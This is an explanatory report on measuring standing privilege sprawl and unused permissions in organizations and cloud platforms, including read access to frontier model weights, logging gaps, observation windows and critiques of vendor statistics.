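# Measuring standing privilege sprawl and unused entitlements in large organizations

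## Standing access, unused permissions and why they are counted

Standing privilege sprawl is the build-up in an organization of always-active access rights that their holders mostly do not need. Large companies, hospitals and ministries all have systems that control who may open a file, change a record or start a program. Administrators add rights when someone joins, changes jobs or takes on a project, but remove them much less often. After a few years, nobody can remember who has access to what. Security teams and auditors try to measure the unneeded rights because people can still use them to do damage.

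Much of the vocabulary goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which has a glossary at the front.

### One engineer, two teams

Hanna joins an AI developer as an engineer on the team that tests new models. An administrator creates an account for her. That account is a principal, which is an entity to which a system grants access. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal "the unit of accountability". The number of principals can differ from the number of people, because Hanna would count as two principals if she had two accounts, and three colleagues sharing one account would count as one. Programs and AI agents can also be principals.

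Hanna's job requires her to read the files where the company keeps its models. A permission covers one action on one resource, so reading one of those files and overwriting it require separate permissions. The company grants permissions in bundles. It has combined forty of them, including those for reading model files and starting test jobs, into a role called "model tester", and has attached that role to a group, which is a list of the accounts on the testing team. Members of a group inherit its roles, as Microsoft describes for its own identity system, so an administrator who adds Hanna to the group grants her all forty permissions in one step.

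A year later Hanna moves to the billing team. Her new manager asks for access to the billing system, and an administrator adds her to the billing group. Nobody takes her off the testing list, so she can still read model files, even though nobody decided that a billing engineer should be able to.

Whether the old role is live depends on how the company uses roles. In textbook role-based access control, a user may hold several roles but works in one at a time, so the tester role would lie idle until Hanna switched to it. Real firms can be looser. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions*, a 2007 field study by Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, draws on three weeks that team members spent inside the security group of an investment bank. It found that all the roles a person held at the bank were in force all the time. Hanna's employer uses roles the same way, so she has standing access to the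 model files, which works at any moment without a fresh request or approval.

The alternative to standing access is eligible access. Microsoft's documentation for its Privileged Identity Management service distinguishes an active assignment, which the user can exercise without doing anything first, from an eligible one, which the user must activate. Activation can require a second login factor, a written reason or a colleague's approval, and it expires after a preset period. Approval is optional, so in a lightly configured system an eligible engineer may only have to fill in a form and answer a prompt on her phone to reach the files. The idea already appears in the 1975 glossary, which defines "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, leaving room for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

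Both active and eligible assignments can have an end date. An active assignment that expires in June is still standing access until June. A permanently eligible engineer can activate her role for as long as she keeps the job, and while it is active she can do everything that someone with a permanent active assignment can. Microsoft says the access is the same, and the only difference is that some people don't need it all the time.

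### Least privilege, and why organizations drift away from it

Hanna's leftover role breaks the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set out this principle, and *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) still presented it to computer-security students four decades later. Mainly, it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways privileged programs can interact, so unintended misuse is less likely, and there are fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse.

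The same page is about software design, but it explains much of why organizations fail at it. People quickly notice when a mechanism wrongly refuses access, but they may not notice when it wrongly allows access, because they don't normally try to use access they don't need. The same is true when an administrator makes the mistake, as in Hanna's case. She would have complained within the hour if she hadn't had the billing role, but nobody has a reason to complain about the tester role.

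*Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (Schneier, 2009) argues that companies err towards too much access because getting the job done matters more than anything else, and that they almost never take access back. Schneier added that M. Eric Johnson of Dartmouth, who co-wrote the bank study, could predict how long people had worked at a firm from how much access they had. The study itself reports only a joke among IT staff that one can trace a person's career through their entitlements (the banks' word for permissions).

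Surplus permissions build up partly because of how access is requested and approved. Working out what a newcomer needs is tedious, so a common request was to copy the permissions of whoever in the department had the most. Many employees reported to several managers at once, and it was often unclear which of them should approve or end access. Where there was no credible manager, IT tended to grant whatever people asked for. Frequent reorganization also made permissions hard to review. One business group of 3,000 people changed its organizational structure 1,000 times within a few months, and the staff reviewing permissions could finish only by working from a frozen snapshot.

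Groups also create unused permissions, even when nobody changes jobs. In *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security Policies*, Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2022) point out that a group's policy has to cover whatever any member uses, so every member also receives permissions that only some of them use. They work at a security vendor, but this point follows from how groups work. They attribute the problem to policies becoming outdated as people switch teams and new services appear, rather than to bad initial design. Administrators rarely update the policies, since a separate one for each user would be too much to maintain.

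Removing access without disrupting work is difficult. During the bank study, the firm was finishing a review of all applications relevant to financial reporting law, and it cut most employees' active permissions by 30 to 50 percent. Many of them then lacked access they needed. Some had not recognized a permission from its description, or had crossed off an application without knowing that the green button on their screen launched it. Others lost access to one application and found that another depended on it. Administrators who have been through this will hesitate to remove anyone's access.

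There is also little to gain from removing permissions. One staff member told Sinclair and colleagues that the firm could not know whether cutting Alice's permissions twice as much as Bob's had reduced her risk twice as much. A wrong removal causes trouble for an identifiable person by the next morning, whereas nobody gets thanked for a breach that a correct removal prevented. Even so, when the same firm asked employees to give up access they didn't need, shortly before their managers were due to review them, they collectively dropped 15 percent of their access to whole applications, more than the staff running the exercise had expected.

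Some people dispute that the surplus is a mistake. Sinclair and Smith, in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, describe medical institutions that let every clinician see every patient's data, because a patient could die if a clinician were wrongly refused access. In *A Longer Leash*, from the Tuck School of Business, Johnson calls least access an aspiration that is "broken everywhere", and he and Xia Zhao propose letting employees raise their own access when they need it, with audits afterwards and penalties for abuse. They make an exception for a firm's most sensitive information.

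Removing too many permissions also makes the count look better than it should. People who lack access share passwords and copy data to places the system doesn't control. The number of principals with access then falls, while the number of people with access stays the same or rises.

### What an intruder gets

If Hanna has access to the model files but never opens them, someone who steals her login still can, because the system cannot distinguish the thief from her. Suppose she holds 100 permissions, forty from testing and sixty from billing, and uses thirty. The thief gets all 100. Kazdagli and colleagues call the unused seventy "dormant permissions". If Hanna really doesn't need them, removing them won't affect her work and will leave a thief with seventy fewer permissions.

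*The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025) describes the intrusion into Microsoft's corporate email. By its account, the attacker first got into an old test account, which had standing access to an application with elevated permissions, and from there reached corporate mailboxes. The white paper promotes a product against standing access, and it asserts that the account accumulated its privileges over time without showing when it acquired them. Even so, the route is instructive because the attacker could start from an account that hardly anyone needed.

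People can also misuse their own surplus access, and permissions can be riskier in combination than separately. Sinclair and colleagues give the example of an accounts clerk who is promoted but keeps the right to write checks so that he can help out at busy times. His new job lets him edit and delete the records of checks. Each right is ordinary on its own, but having both lets him steal money and delete the evidence.

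### Tier 0, workload identities and frontier weights

Tier 0 is the set of accounts, groups and machines that control an organization's identity system and, through it, everything else. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* now calls a somewhat wider version of this set the control plane. *What is Tier Zero* (Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler, 2023) also includes in Tier 0 whatever those assets depend on for their security, such as the virtualization software that a login server runs on.

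A workload identity is an account for software, such as a nightly backup job or an AI agent, rather than for a person. Microsoft treats applications as principals, like users and groups, and gives them access through the same kind of role.

Tier-0 administrators and backup jobs are easy to miss when a company asks which of its people have permission to read the model files. An administrator may have no such permission, but she can add herself to Hanna's old group in a minute. Her effective access, which includes anything she could do by changing permissions, therefore covers the files. The backup job may read all of them each night, but it doesn't appear on any list of employees. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* warns that attackers often target accounts with permanent administrative rights, including those of services and applications.

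Hanna's leftover role is serious because the files contain frontier weights, the weights of a developer's most capable models. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a readable copy and suitable hardware and software can run the model.

Stealing model weights requires only read access. An administrator can often repair damage from a write permission by restoring the file from a backup, and a company can change a leaked password so that the old one no longer works. Neither remedy helps with stolen weights, because the content itself is valuable and copying leaves the original intact. Revoking Hanna's access the next day prevents another copy but does nothing about the one already made. Whoever has that copy can run the model without the monitoring, filters and account bans that a developer can put around a model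 on its own servers. Johnson's audits and penalties offer little here, because punishing the person responsible does not bring the copy back.

Eligible access also counts, because an engineer who must request access first needs only one activation long enough to copy the weights. A weight reader is therefore any principal, human or software, with standing or eligible effective access to a readable copy of the weights. This excludes a principal that can fetch an encrypted file but can never obtain the key.

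### Three separate questions

Measuring how much of the granted access people use means comparing Hanna's 100 permissions with the logs of what she did, then doing the same for everyone else. It is easy to measure something slightly different by mistake. Sinclair and colleagues reported examples from bank staff in which 50 to 90 percent of the people with access to a particular data store also had old access they no longer needed. Schneier gives the same range as an estimate for employees of large organizations in general, and Tuck School of Business gives it as a finding about an investment bank's employees. These are probably all the same figure. Each version counts people, so someone with one leftover permission counts as much as someone with 500, and the figure can't be read as a share of permissions.

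Usage logs are much less helpful for counting the principals that hold the most powerful access. An engineer who reads frontier weights every day for good reasons and Hanna, who hasn't touched them for a year, can both read the weights, so both belong in the count, along with the tier-0 administrators and the backup job. A company could delete thousands of unused permissions on its expense system and greatly improve its usage figures while every weight reader kept their access. Removing Hanna from the testing group would barely change those figures, but it would reduce the number of weight readers by one.

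Finding out whether either number is falling requires repeated counts under the same definition, and the choice of definition can change the answer. If the company moves ten engineers from standing to eligible access, its count of standing readers drops by ten, but the number of accounts that can obtain a copy of the weights does not change.

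## Measuring the gap between granted and used permissions

The unused-permission share is the fraction of granted permissions with no logged use during the observation window, the period of logs that an analyst searches. If an account holds G permissions and used U of them in the window, the share is 1 − U/G. Hanna holds 100 permissions and used 30, so the share is 70 percent. Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what to count as one permission and what to accept as evidence of use. Two careful analysts who decide these differently can report 0 percent and 98 percent for the same engineer.

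### From a list of grants to a percentage

An analyst first decides which accounts, systems and dates to include. She has to choose whether to count contractors, disabled accounts and software, and keep to that choice, because counts over different sets of accounts can't show a trend. Dates matter because a list of grants describes a single day, whereas the logs cover months. Someone who joined three weeks ago has had only three weeks to use his permissions, so a lack of logged use means less for him than for someone who has been there all year. When a role is less than 90 days old, Google looks only at the time since the grant, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*.

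The analyst next expands every grant into individual permissions. Hanna's record in the access system may show only two groups, but the analyst has to trace each group to its roles and each role to its permissions. The resulting list can be very long. Google's Project Editor role includes more than two thousand permissions, according to a Google Cloud blog post about an imaginary user whose administrator gave her the role because he didn't understand what she needed.

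Wildcards, which stand for a whole family of actions, make the list even longer. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (Yi, 2024), an undergraduate thesis, sorts grants on Amazon Web Services (AWS) into four levels: every action in every service, every action in one service, all the reads or all the writes in one service, and a single action. A grant at the second level takes up one line of a policy but covers every action in the service, including any that AWS adds later, so the number of granted permissions can rise even when no administrator grants anything.

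The finished list has one row for each combination of account, action and resource. If Hanna gets the same permission from two groups, it still takes one row, but an administrator would have to change both groups to remove it. The analyst also deletes rows that another rule blocks and adds permissions that come from outside the account's own roles, such as those from a storage folder's own list of who may read it. The last-accessed reports that AWS offers for finding unused permissions cover only the policies on an account or its groups. If an engineer can read a folder only because the folder's policy names her, the report won't include that permission. The reports also don't account for limits that a parent organization can impose, so some of the permissions they list may not work. Google's recommendations similarly leave out access lists on individual objects and the separate permission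 system of Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across a cluster of machines.

The analyst then joins the list to the usage logs and marks a row as used if the logs contain a successful request by that account for that action on that resource. Matching them can be difficult because, as Yi notes, one click in the AWS console may require several actions. The last-accessed data for services also include all attempts, including denied ones, so AWS refers readers to CloudTrail, its request log, to find out which succeeded.

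These reports don't capture the use of every permission. For example, AWS doesn't track PassRole, which lets someone hand a role to a cloud service, so it looks unused even when people use it often. Analysts should classify such permissions as unobservable rather than unused. If twenty of Hanna's seventy apparently unused permissions are unobservable, an analyst can tell from the logs only that between 50 and 70 percent of her permissions are unused.

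After computing the share, the analyst has to check the result before anyone removes permissions. A permission without a log entry may be one that nobody needs, one that nobody happened to need during the window, or one whose use the system never recorded.

### Actions, buckets or services

Suppose an engineer has full access to Amazon S3, the AWS file storage service, where her company has forty buckets, which are roughly top-level folders. Assume S3 has 106 actions, although the real total changes as AWS adds features. During the window, she used two actions, listing files and reading them, on three of the buckets. The company then cuts her grant to four actions, including those two, but the grant still covers all forty buckets.

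| Unit | Used | Granted before the cut | Unused before | Granted after the cut | Unused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Buckets | 3 | 40 | 92.5% | 40 | 92.5% |
| Actions | 2 | 106 | 98.1% | 4 | 50% |
| Action-bucket pairs | 6 | 4,240 | 99.9% | 160 | 96.3% |

(The last row treats every action as if it applied to every bucket, which is a simplification.)

A security team that reports by action can say it has cut the unused share from 98.1 to 50 percent. The engineer can still read every file in all forty buckets, and so can anyone who steals her login, so the files are no more secret than before. The cut does limit the damage an accident or a thief can do, because she can no longer delete a bucket or rewrite the rules about who may open it.

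If the concern is data theft, the relevant count is the 37 buckets she can read but never does. Counting by service is misleading here because one request to one bucket marks all of S3 as used. It works better for finding whole services that an account could lose without disruption, such as a billing clerk's access to machine-learning tools.

Another drawback of counting by action is that no company can get the figure close to zero. Yi argues that granting only single actions is impossible in practice, because an administrator would have to work out every action behind every task, and duties change so often that there would be too many requests for more access. The thesis recommends starting with full access to the services a team uses and then narrowing some of them to read-only. A company that follows this advice will always have a high unused share by action. Google's customers face the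 same problem if they rely on the roles that Google writes and maintains. Google Cloud says that a principal with one of these roles will keep at least a few unused permissions, and possibly many.

Analysts also have to choose between counting groups and counting members. Suppose fifty engineers belong to a group and only one of them uses a particular permission. The unused share for that permission is 0 percent when counted by group, because someone in the group uses it, but 98 percent when counted by member, because 49 of the fifty don't. The group figure helps an administrator find permissions she can delete from the group's policy without disrupting anyone's work. The member figure better reflects what an attacker would gain by stealing a random login, and it also shows when a group should be split in two.

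The units described so far count permission to read a frontier model the same as permission to change a dashboard's color. Some analysts count only permissions on a short list of sensitive actions and resources, which keeps trivial permissions from dominating the total. Others weight each permission by a risk score, but this makes the resulting percentage harder to check because it depends on someone's opinion of how much worse one permission is than another.

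### Idle accounts and averages

Suppose 100 accounts hold 100 permissions each. Forty accounts use ten permissions each, and the other sixty are idle. Together the accounts use 400 of their 10,000 permissions, so 96 percent are unused. If an administrator deletes the idle accounts, the remaining accounts use 400 of 4,000 permissions, and the unused share falls to 90 percent. Each of the forty active accounts still has ninety unused permissions.

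A reader who saw only the two percentages might wrongly conclude that use had more than doubled, or that someone had trimmed the staff's roles. The percentages also understate the improvement. The administrator removed 6,000 of the 9,600 unused permissions and left attackers sixty fewer logins to steal, but the unused share fell by only six points. It is better to report the number of idle accounts, the number of unused permissions and the unused share among active accounts separately.

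When accounts differ in size, the unused share also depends on how an analyst averages them. Suppose an administrator uses 100 of 2,000 permissions, and nineteen clerks each use fifteen of twenty. Pooling all the permissions gives 385 used out of 2,380, so 84 percent are unused. Calculating the unused share for each account and averaging the twenty results gives 28.5 percent. The pooled figure mostly reflects the administrator, while the average mostly reflects the clerks. Both are correct, but a company that switches from one to the other between reports will show a large change even if permissions and usage stayed the same.

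### How long to watch

A short observation window makes needed permissions look unused. Suppose someone uses a permission at random times, but at a steady average rate of r times a year. The chance of seeing no use in a window of d days is then e^(−rd/365), the Poisson formula for zero events. For a permission used once a year on average and a 90-day window, that chance is e^(−90/365), or about 78 percent.

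| Average use | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 400 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 92% | 85% | 78% | 33% |
| Four times a year | 72% | 52% | 37% | 1% |
| Monthly | 37% | 14% | 5% | under 0.1% |

If Hanna's new job included twenty permissions that she needed about once a year each, roughly sixteen would look unused after 90 days, and about seven would still look unused after 400. It would take a three-year window to reduce the share that wrongly look unused to 5 percent.

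The cloud providers mostly use a 90-day window. That is how far back customers can search in CloudTrail's event history, according to AWS, and it is the longest period that Google's role recommendations consider. Google Cloud lets customers ask for recommendations on a project after only 30 or 60 days but cautions that they may be less accurate. AWS keeps last-accessed data for whole services for at least 400 days in regions where it has collected them that long. When it first extended these data to S3 actions, it had only 50 days of history. In the AWS blog post about that launch, a hypothetical administrator removes write permissions that a role hasn't used for 30 days. By the table above, a permission that somebody uses monthly has a 37 percent chance of being removed under that rule.

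Real use isn't random, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk of missing it. Work that follows the calendar is easier to catch than the formula suggests. If a finance team runs a report at the end of every quarter, a 90-day window will nearly always include one of those dates, so the risk of missing it is around 1 percent, not the 37 percent the formula gives. A job that runs every January will always appear in a 400-day window but never in one that runs from April to June. The analyst can often allow for this by asking which tasks are seasonal before choosing the dates.

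Other use comes in clusters, which makes it harder to detect. A colleague on four months' parental leave uses none of her permissions during a 90-day window but will need all of them on the day she returns. The same problem arises with an engineer who works intensively on model files for six weeks and then spends half a year on something else.

Measuring use doesn't work for emergency permissions. A company may keep an account for restoring its login system after an attack, and nobody will use it in a year without one. The logs can't show that the company needs this account, however long the measurement window. Companies should keep emergency access on a separate list with a named owner for each entry, exclude it from the unused share, and test it occasionally. A test leaves a log entry and shows whether the account still works. Every report should include the list and its length, or people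 will start using it to keep permissions they don't want to lose.

Longer windows can also mislead, because they can count permissions from a former job as used. Hanna last opened the model files about a year ago, when she was still a tester. A 90-day window correctly shows her old permissions as unused, but a 400-day window counts them as used because it includes her last weeks on the testing team. Comparing the two windows is an easy way to find people like her. Permissions used in the past 400 days but not in the past 90 belong either to someone with seasonal work or to someone who has changed jobs, and a manager can usually tell which. Lengthening the window also lowers the unused share without any change in access, so a company that changes its window should recompute its old figures with the new one.

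### What the clouds record unless someone changes the settings

So far we have assumed that using a permission leaves a log entry. But none of the three big cloud providers logs reads of stored files by default, and those reads are what matter most with model weights.

The providers distinguish between managing a resource and working with the data inside it. Creating a storage bucket or changing who may open it is a management operation, while reading a file in the bucket is a data operation. On AWS, CloudTrail doesn't log data operations such as S3 downloads by default, and logging them costs extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. The last-accessed reports don't show which data operations were used either, because AWS excludes them from the action-level information.

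Google's storage service behaves similarly. Customers cannot turn off its log of administrative changes, but reads of objects go into a separate log that stays empty until a customer enables it, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*. That log is off by default because of the volume of data, except in BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Google bases its recommendations on aggregated access data that it collects itself, so an analyst who repeats the calculation from the customer's audit logs may get a different answer.

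Every customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud gets a log of management operations, but it typically leaves out reads, according to the company's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*. Azure deletes the entries after 90 days unless the customer exports them. Reading a stored file or fetching a password from Azure's secrets vault appears only in the resource logs, which customers have to set up themselves.

With these defaults, the logs contain no read entries for either the engineer who reads frontier weights every day or Hanna, who never does. An analyst who treats missing entries as non-use will conclude that all read permissions on the weights are unused, and might cut off the people who are training the next model. Management permissions will look comparatively well used, because the default logs do record their use. The logs therefore understate use most for read permissions, which are what someone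 needs to steal the weights.

AWS lets customers choose which operations and buckets to log, so a developer could record every read of the bucket that holds its model weights without logging everything else. The log covers only reads made after logging is switched on, so a company that wants 90 days of evidence about who reads its weights has to start at least 90 days before it needs that evidence.

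Even when logging is turned on, the records can be incomplete. Google Cloud's logs don't cover access to public objects. When a logged-in user downloads a file through a browser outside Google's own console, Google redacts the user's email and IP address from the entry. The analyst can see that somebody read the file but not who, so the reader's permission still looks unused. Google also puts listing a bucket's objects, viewing an object's size and downloading its contents in the same log category, so an analyst who wants to count only downloads has to filter by operation name. Microsoft says Azure's Storage Analytics logs requests on a "best-effort basis", which means that most requests produce an entry but Microsoft doesn't guarantee that all of them do.

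A simple test catches most of these problems. The analyst asks someone with legitimate access to read a particular file in the usual way at an agreed time, then looks for that read in her data. If it is missing, any read permission her results list as "unused" may have been used.

### Use that nobody needed

Logs can also make a surplus permission look necessary, most simply when people share an account. If three colleagues use one login and only one of them reads the model files, the read permission counts as used, and the log doesn't show that the other two could do without it.

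Storage keys create the same problem on a larger scale. Azure lets programs open files with an account key or a signed link instead of a personal login. Anyone who has the key or link can use it, and Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* states that neither lets a company audit individual identities. The network address in the log may hint at who used it. For signed links, the log also contains a fingerprint of the link's signature, so a company that recorded who received each link can trace its use to that recipient. Microsoft recommends blocking both methods and moving to personal logins.

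Scanners can also make unused permissions look used. Google Cloud lets a program check whether it holds certain permissions, and it counts each permission checked as used. If a security tool running under an account checks 500 permissions, all 500 will look active, even though the account did nothing with any of them. Google's web console can have a similar but smaller effect. Someone who edits a virtual machine there also uses the permission to view its settings, because the console displays them in the process.

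The remedy is to check what kinds of requests make up the use. Microsoft describes an Azure storage account with little traffic, where every request is a listing or a query about the account's properties and nobody reads or writes files. An inventory program could easily generate such traffic, and an analyst who subtracts it will find the account close to idle.

The nightly backup job legitimately uses its permission to read every model file. But if an analyst measures use by file and ignores which account did the reading, the backup makes every file look busy, and she misses the unused permissions of forty people who never open those files. She needs to join the logs on both the account and the resource.

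Finally, a log entry shows that an account used a permission, but not whether it had a good reason to. If an intruder steals Hanna's login and uses her old tester role to copy model files, the role will count as used, and a cleanup that removes only unused permissions will leave it in place. When a permission is suddenly used after months without activity, reviewers should find out why before treating that use as evidence of need.

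### Working out needs from program code

For software, an analyst can examine the source code instead of the logs. The analyst, or more likely a tool, finds each call to a cloud service, looks up the permission it requires, and compares the resulting list with the permissions the account holds. *Permissions on the Loose* uses this approach and notes that log-based methods miss any part of a program that didn't run during the observation window.

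*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) covers serverless applications, which are small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Code analysis can measure their excess permissions before the applications go live.

Suppose the backup job's account holds 100 permissions, and the logs for the past 90 days show ten in use. The code contains calls that need 25, including those ten. The other fifteen are for rebuilding files after a disk failure, and no disk has failed. So 90 percent of the permissions are unused according to the logs, but only 75 percent are unneeded according to the code. An administrator who relied on the logs would remove the fifteen permissions needed to recover from a disk failure.

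Code analysis also produces errors. Old programs contain code that can no longer run, and a tool may count the permissions for that code as needed. A program may also read the name of a bucket from a settings file when it starts. The analysis can then show that the program reads files but not which ones, so it can't identify buckets the program has access to but doesn't need. The method doesn't work for people at all, because their future tasks aren't written in source code. It probably doesn't work for AI agents either, since an agent that decides for itself which commands to run may do things that its source code never mentions.

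Where both code analysis and usage logs are available, comparing their results helps decide how to handle each permission. A permission that the code doesn't need and that doesn't appear in the logs is among the safest to remove. If the code needs a permission that doesn't appear in the logs, it is probably for rare events and should stay or become available on request. If the logs show use of a permission that the code doesn't need, either the analysis missed something or someone other than the program is using its login. The second possibility calls for an investigation the same day.

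### Removing permissions in stages

Even a careful measurement will be wrong about some permissions. Google Cloud never recommends a role that lacks a permission the principal used in the past 90 days, and it tries to predict which other permissions the principal will need, but it doesn't guarantee that its recommendations won't break anything. Asking the people who hold the permissions helps, but they make mistakes too, as the employees in the bank study did.

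Administrators do better to remove permissions in stages and make each stage easy to undo. They can disable an idle account for a few months before deleting it. They can save the old policy so that restoring it takes minutes and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. They can begin with a few members of a team and watch for refused requests, which show up faster than complaints do. They can also turn standing access into eligible access, which people can activate themselves if they turn out to need it. Google Cloud's *Policy Intelligence release notes* describe a preview feature from May 2026 that does this for groups, replacing permanent grants with temporary ones on demand. Whichever method administrators choose, someone must be able to restore access at any hour, or after the first emergency people will go back to keeping permissions just in case.

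The number of restorations gives a rough check on the measurement. If administrators remove 200 permissions and have to restore ten within 90 days, at least 5 percent of the removals were mistakes. The true figure is probably higher, because some people won't need a removed permission again until later. If somebody needs a permission once a year on average, there is a 78 percent chance that it goes unused in the 90 days before removal, and the same chance that nobody needs it in the 90 days after. Few restorations in the first 90 days are therefore only weak evidence that the removals were correct.

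The evidence needed before removing a permission depends on whether removing it wrongly or keeping it unnecessarily would do more harm. Wrongly removing permission to restart a payment system could stop the business for an hour, while keeping it for another quarter does little harm, so it makes sense to wait for a long period without use. Read access to frontier model weights justifies a shorter wait, because an engineer who wrongly loses access can get it back the same morning, but the company can't recover a stolen copy. A developer can reasonably remove that access after 30 days without use and accept that some people will have to ask for it again.

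## What published studies found about unused permissions

Most published figures on unused permissions come from companies that sell software for finding and removing them, because these companies can see their customers' access settings and logs, which outside researchers rarely can. The companies also benefit when the problem looks large. Their headline figures fall between 92 and 99 percent but can't be compared directly, because some count accounts, others count permissions, and the studies cover very different groups.

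### Microsoft's three reports

Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* draws on risk assessments at more than 150 organizations. More than 90 percent of identities (Microsoft's term for principals) used less than 5 percent of the permissions they held. Microsoft did not state the period over which it measured use. On the last page, Microsoft invites readers to try CloudKnox, its new tool for cutting unused permissions.

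A graphic in the same report presents the finding as "95% of permissions are unused", which doesn't follow. The finding doesn't cover the other tenth of identities. If they used every permission they held, average use per identity could be as high as 14.5 percent. The share of all permissions that are used is even less certain, because a few accounts may hold most of them.

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* repeated the analysis on more than 500 risk assessments and found that, overall, identities used 1 percent of their permissions. Microsoft said the gap between permissions granted and used had grown since 2021, but it had no comparable overall figure for that year.

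Use was probably this low because more than half of the identities in the 2023 report were "super admins", with access to every permission and every resource. An administrator who held 10,000 permissions, for example, would have to use 100 different ones within 90 days to reach 1 percent, and few jobs involve that many kinds of action. A company that grants administrator roles freely will therefore almost certainly have a low percentage.

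Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* covers 209 million identities that Microsoft's commercial product Entra Permissions Management found in customers' clouds during 2023. Human and workload (software) identities together used 2 percent of their permissions, and workload identities alone used 3 percent.

The reports don't reliably show that use fell to 1 percent and then doubled, mainly because they covered different organizations. Microsoft offers a risk assessment as part of a free trial, so many organizations in the 2021 and 2023 samples were probably prospective customers who hadn't yet removed unused permissions. The 2024 sample consists of customers who already had a tool for removing them. Rounding could also exaggerate the increase, since a change from 1.4 to 1.5 percent would be reported as a change from 1 to 2.

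The share of workload identities that were inactive was over 40 percent in the 2021 report, over 80 percent in the 2023 report and 40 percent in the 2024 report. Microsoft credits the drop to its product, which it says made inactive accounts visible to customers. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't explain why the share had doubled earlier. A change of sample could explain both the rise and the fall. In the 2023 report, more than 40 percent of identities were inactive on AWS and more than 70 percent on Azure, so a sample with more Azure customers would show a higher share even if nobody behaved differently.

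The definition of "inactive" also changed. In 2023, it meant that an identity had used none of its permissions in 90 days. The 2024 definition also required that the identity hadn't logged in during that time. An account that logs in and does nothing else is inactive under the 2023 definition but apparently active under the 2024 one.

Only one of Microsoft's figures tracks the same customers over time. Those who had used the product since 2022 improved by 21 points on its Permission Creep Index, a risk score that compares granted permissions with used ones and accounts for access to high-risk resources. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the product because there was no comparison group, and customers who weren't improving may have stopped using it.

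Microsoft's count of permissions is also easy to misread. It must be the number of different permissions the cloud platforms offer, but Microsoft's wording has changed. In 2021 and 2023 it wrote of more than 40,000 permissions that "can be granted", and in 2024 of 51,000 permissions "granted to those identities". If 51,000 were a count of grants, there would be one permission for every 4,100 identities, which is absurd. The increase shows that the platforms added features, but not whether administrators gave out more access. Microsoft puts the increase at 22 percent. An increase from 40,000 to 51,000 would be 27.5 percent, so the earlier number was probably closer to 41,800.

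The 2024 report counts 174.3 million workload identities and 34.5 million human ones, about five to one, but also gives the ratio as ten to one. Microsoft may have pooled all identities for one figure and averaged over organizations for the other. The three reports are best treated as snapshots of different groups. In the two that give an overall figure, the share of granted permissions that were used was 1 or 2 percent.

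### Vendors that count accounts

In 2022, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a larger study than Microsoft's first one. It analyzed more than 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts at 200 organizations and found that 99 percent of the users, roles, services and resources had excessive permissions, meaning ones unused for 60 days or more.

An identity apparently needs only one unused permission to count towards the 99 percent. Someone who used 99 of her 100 permissions in those two months would count the same as someone who used none. Since Google Cloud says that its ready-made roles always leave a few permissions unused, even a well-run company would score close to 100 percent. Unit 42's more informative finding is that policies written by the cloud providers granted 2.5 times more permissions than those that customers wrote, and that most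 customers preferred the providers' versions. Unit 42's first recommendation is to adopt a type of product that Palo Alto Networks sells.

Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* reports that, on average, 92 percent of identities with access to sensitive permissions, such as those for destroying data or changing identity settings, did not use them over 90 days. The title doesn't match this finding, because the figure is a share of identities, not permissions, and covers only 90 days. Sonrai also applies the 92 percent to a hypothetical company with 11,000 identities and concludes that 10,120 of them hold privileges they don't use. That would be right only if all 11,000 had sensitive permissions.

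Still, Sonrai's measure has an advantage over a count of all permissions, because it leaves out the trivial ones. Sonrai also found that 87 percent of the accounts that didn't use their sensitive permissions belonged to machines. The company sells a service that blocks unused sensitive permissions until someone asks for them, and says that its customers receive an average of six such requests per 90 days. This suggests that removals rarely disrupt work, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how many permissions the customers had blocked.

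Sources also disagree about what a figure in Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* measures. Tenable sells tools for finding security weaknesses, and its data are anonymized records from cloud and enterprise systems, according to SC Media. Tenable says that 52 percent of non-human identities have critical excessive permissions, compared with 37 percent of human ones, but a Tenable marketing manager quoted by Information Security Buzz says that 52 percent of organizations have such non-human identities. The manager's version would count a company in full even if only one of its 10,000 service accounts had such permissions. The version about identities is more likely to be right because it matches Tenable's own text and makes the comparison with human identities meaningful.

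Tenable also reports that 18 percent of organizations have roles that AWS's AI services can assume and that carry critical or high excessive permissions. The figure counts organizations, so it doesn't show how many such roles exist or whether an AI service has ever used one.

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, measured the age of access keys across thousands of its customers for *State of Cloud Security* (2026). Access keys are long-lived passwords that programs use. Among AWS users with an active key, the share whose key was more than three years old rose from 20 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2026. The report doesn't give the share of permissions that go unused, and an old key may be in daily use, so the finding is evidence of poor upkeep, not of unused access. Datadog states whom it counted and publishes many of its log queries, so a company can run much the same measurement on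 itself. Microsoft, Unit 42 and Sonrai provide nothing comparable with their figures.

### Office workers and business applications

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, a joint study with Cyera published in March 2026, covers permissions in business applications such as customer databases. Oso sells access controls for AI agents, and Cyera sells data security. The 2.4 million workers in the study held 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 each, and left 96 percent of them unused over 90 days.

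Oso counts permissions by action, so unopened files don't account for the 96 percent figure. It measured record access separately and found that workers accessed 9 percent of the sensitive records they could reach.

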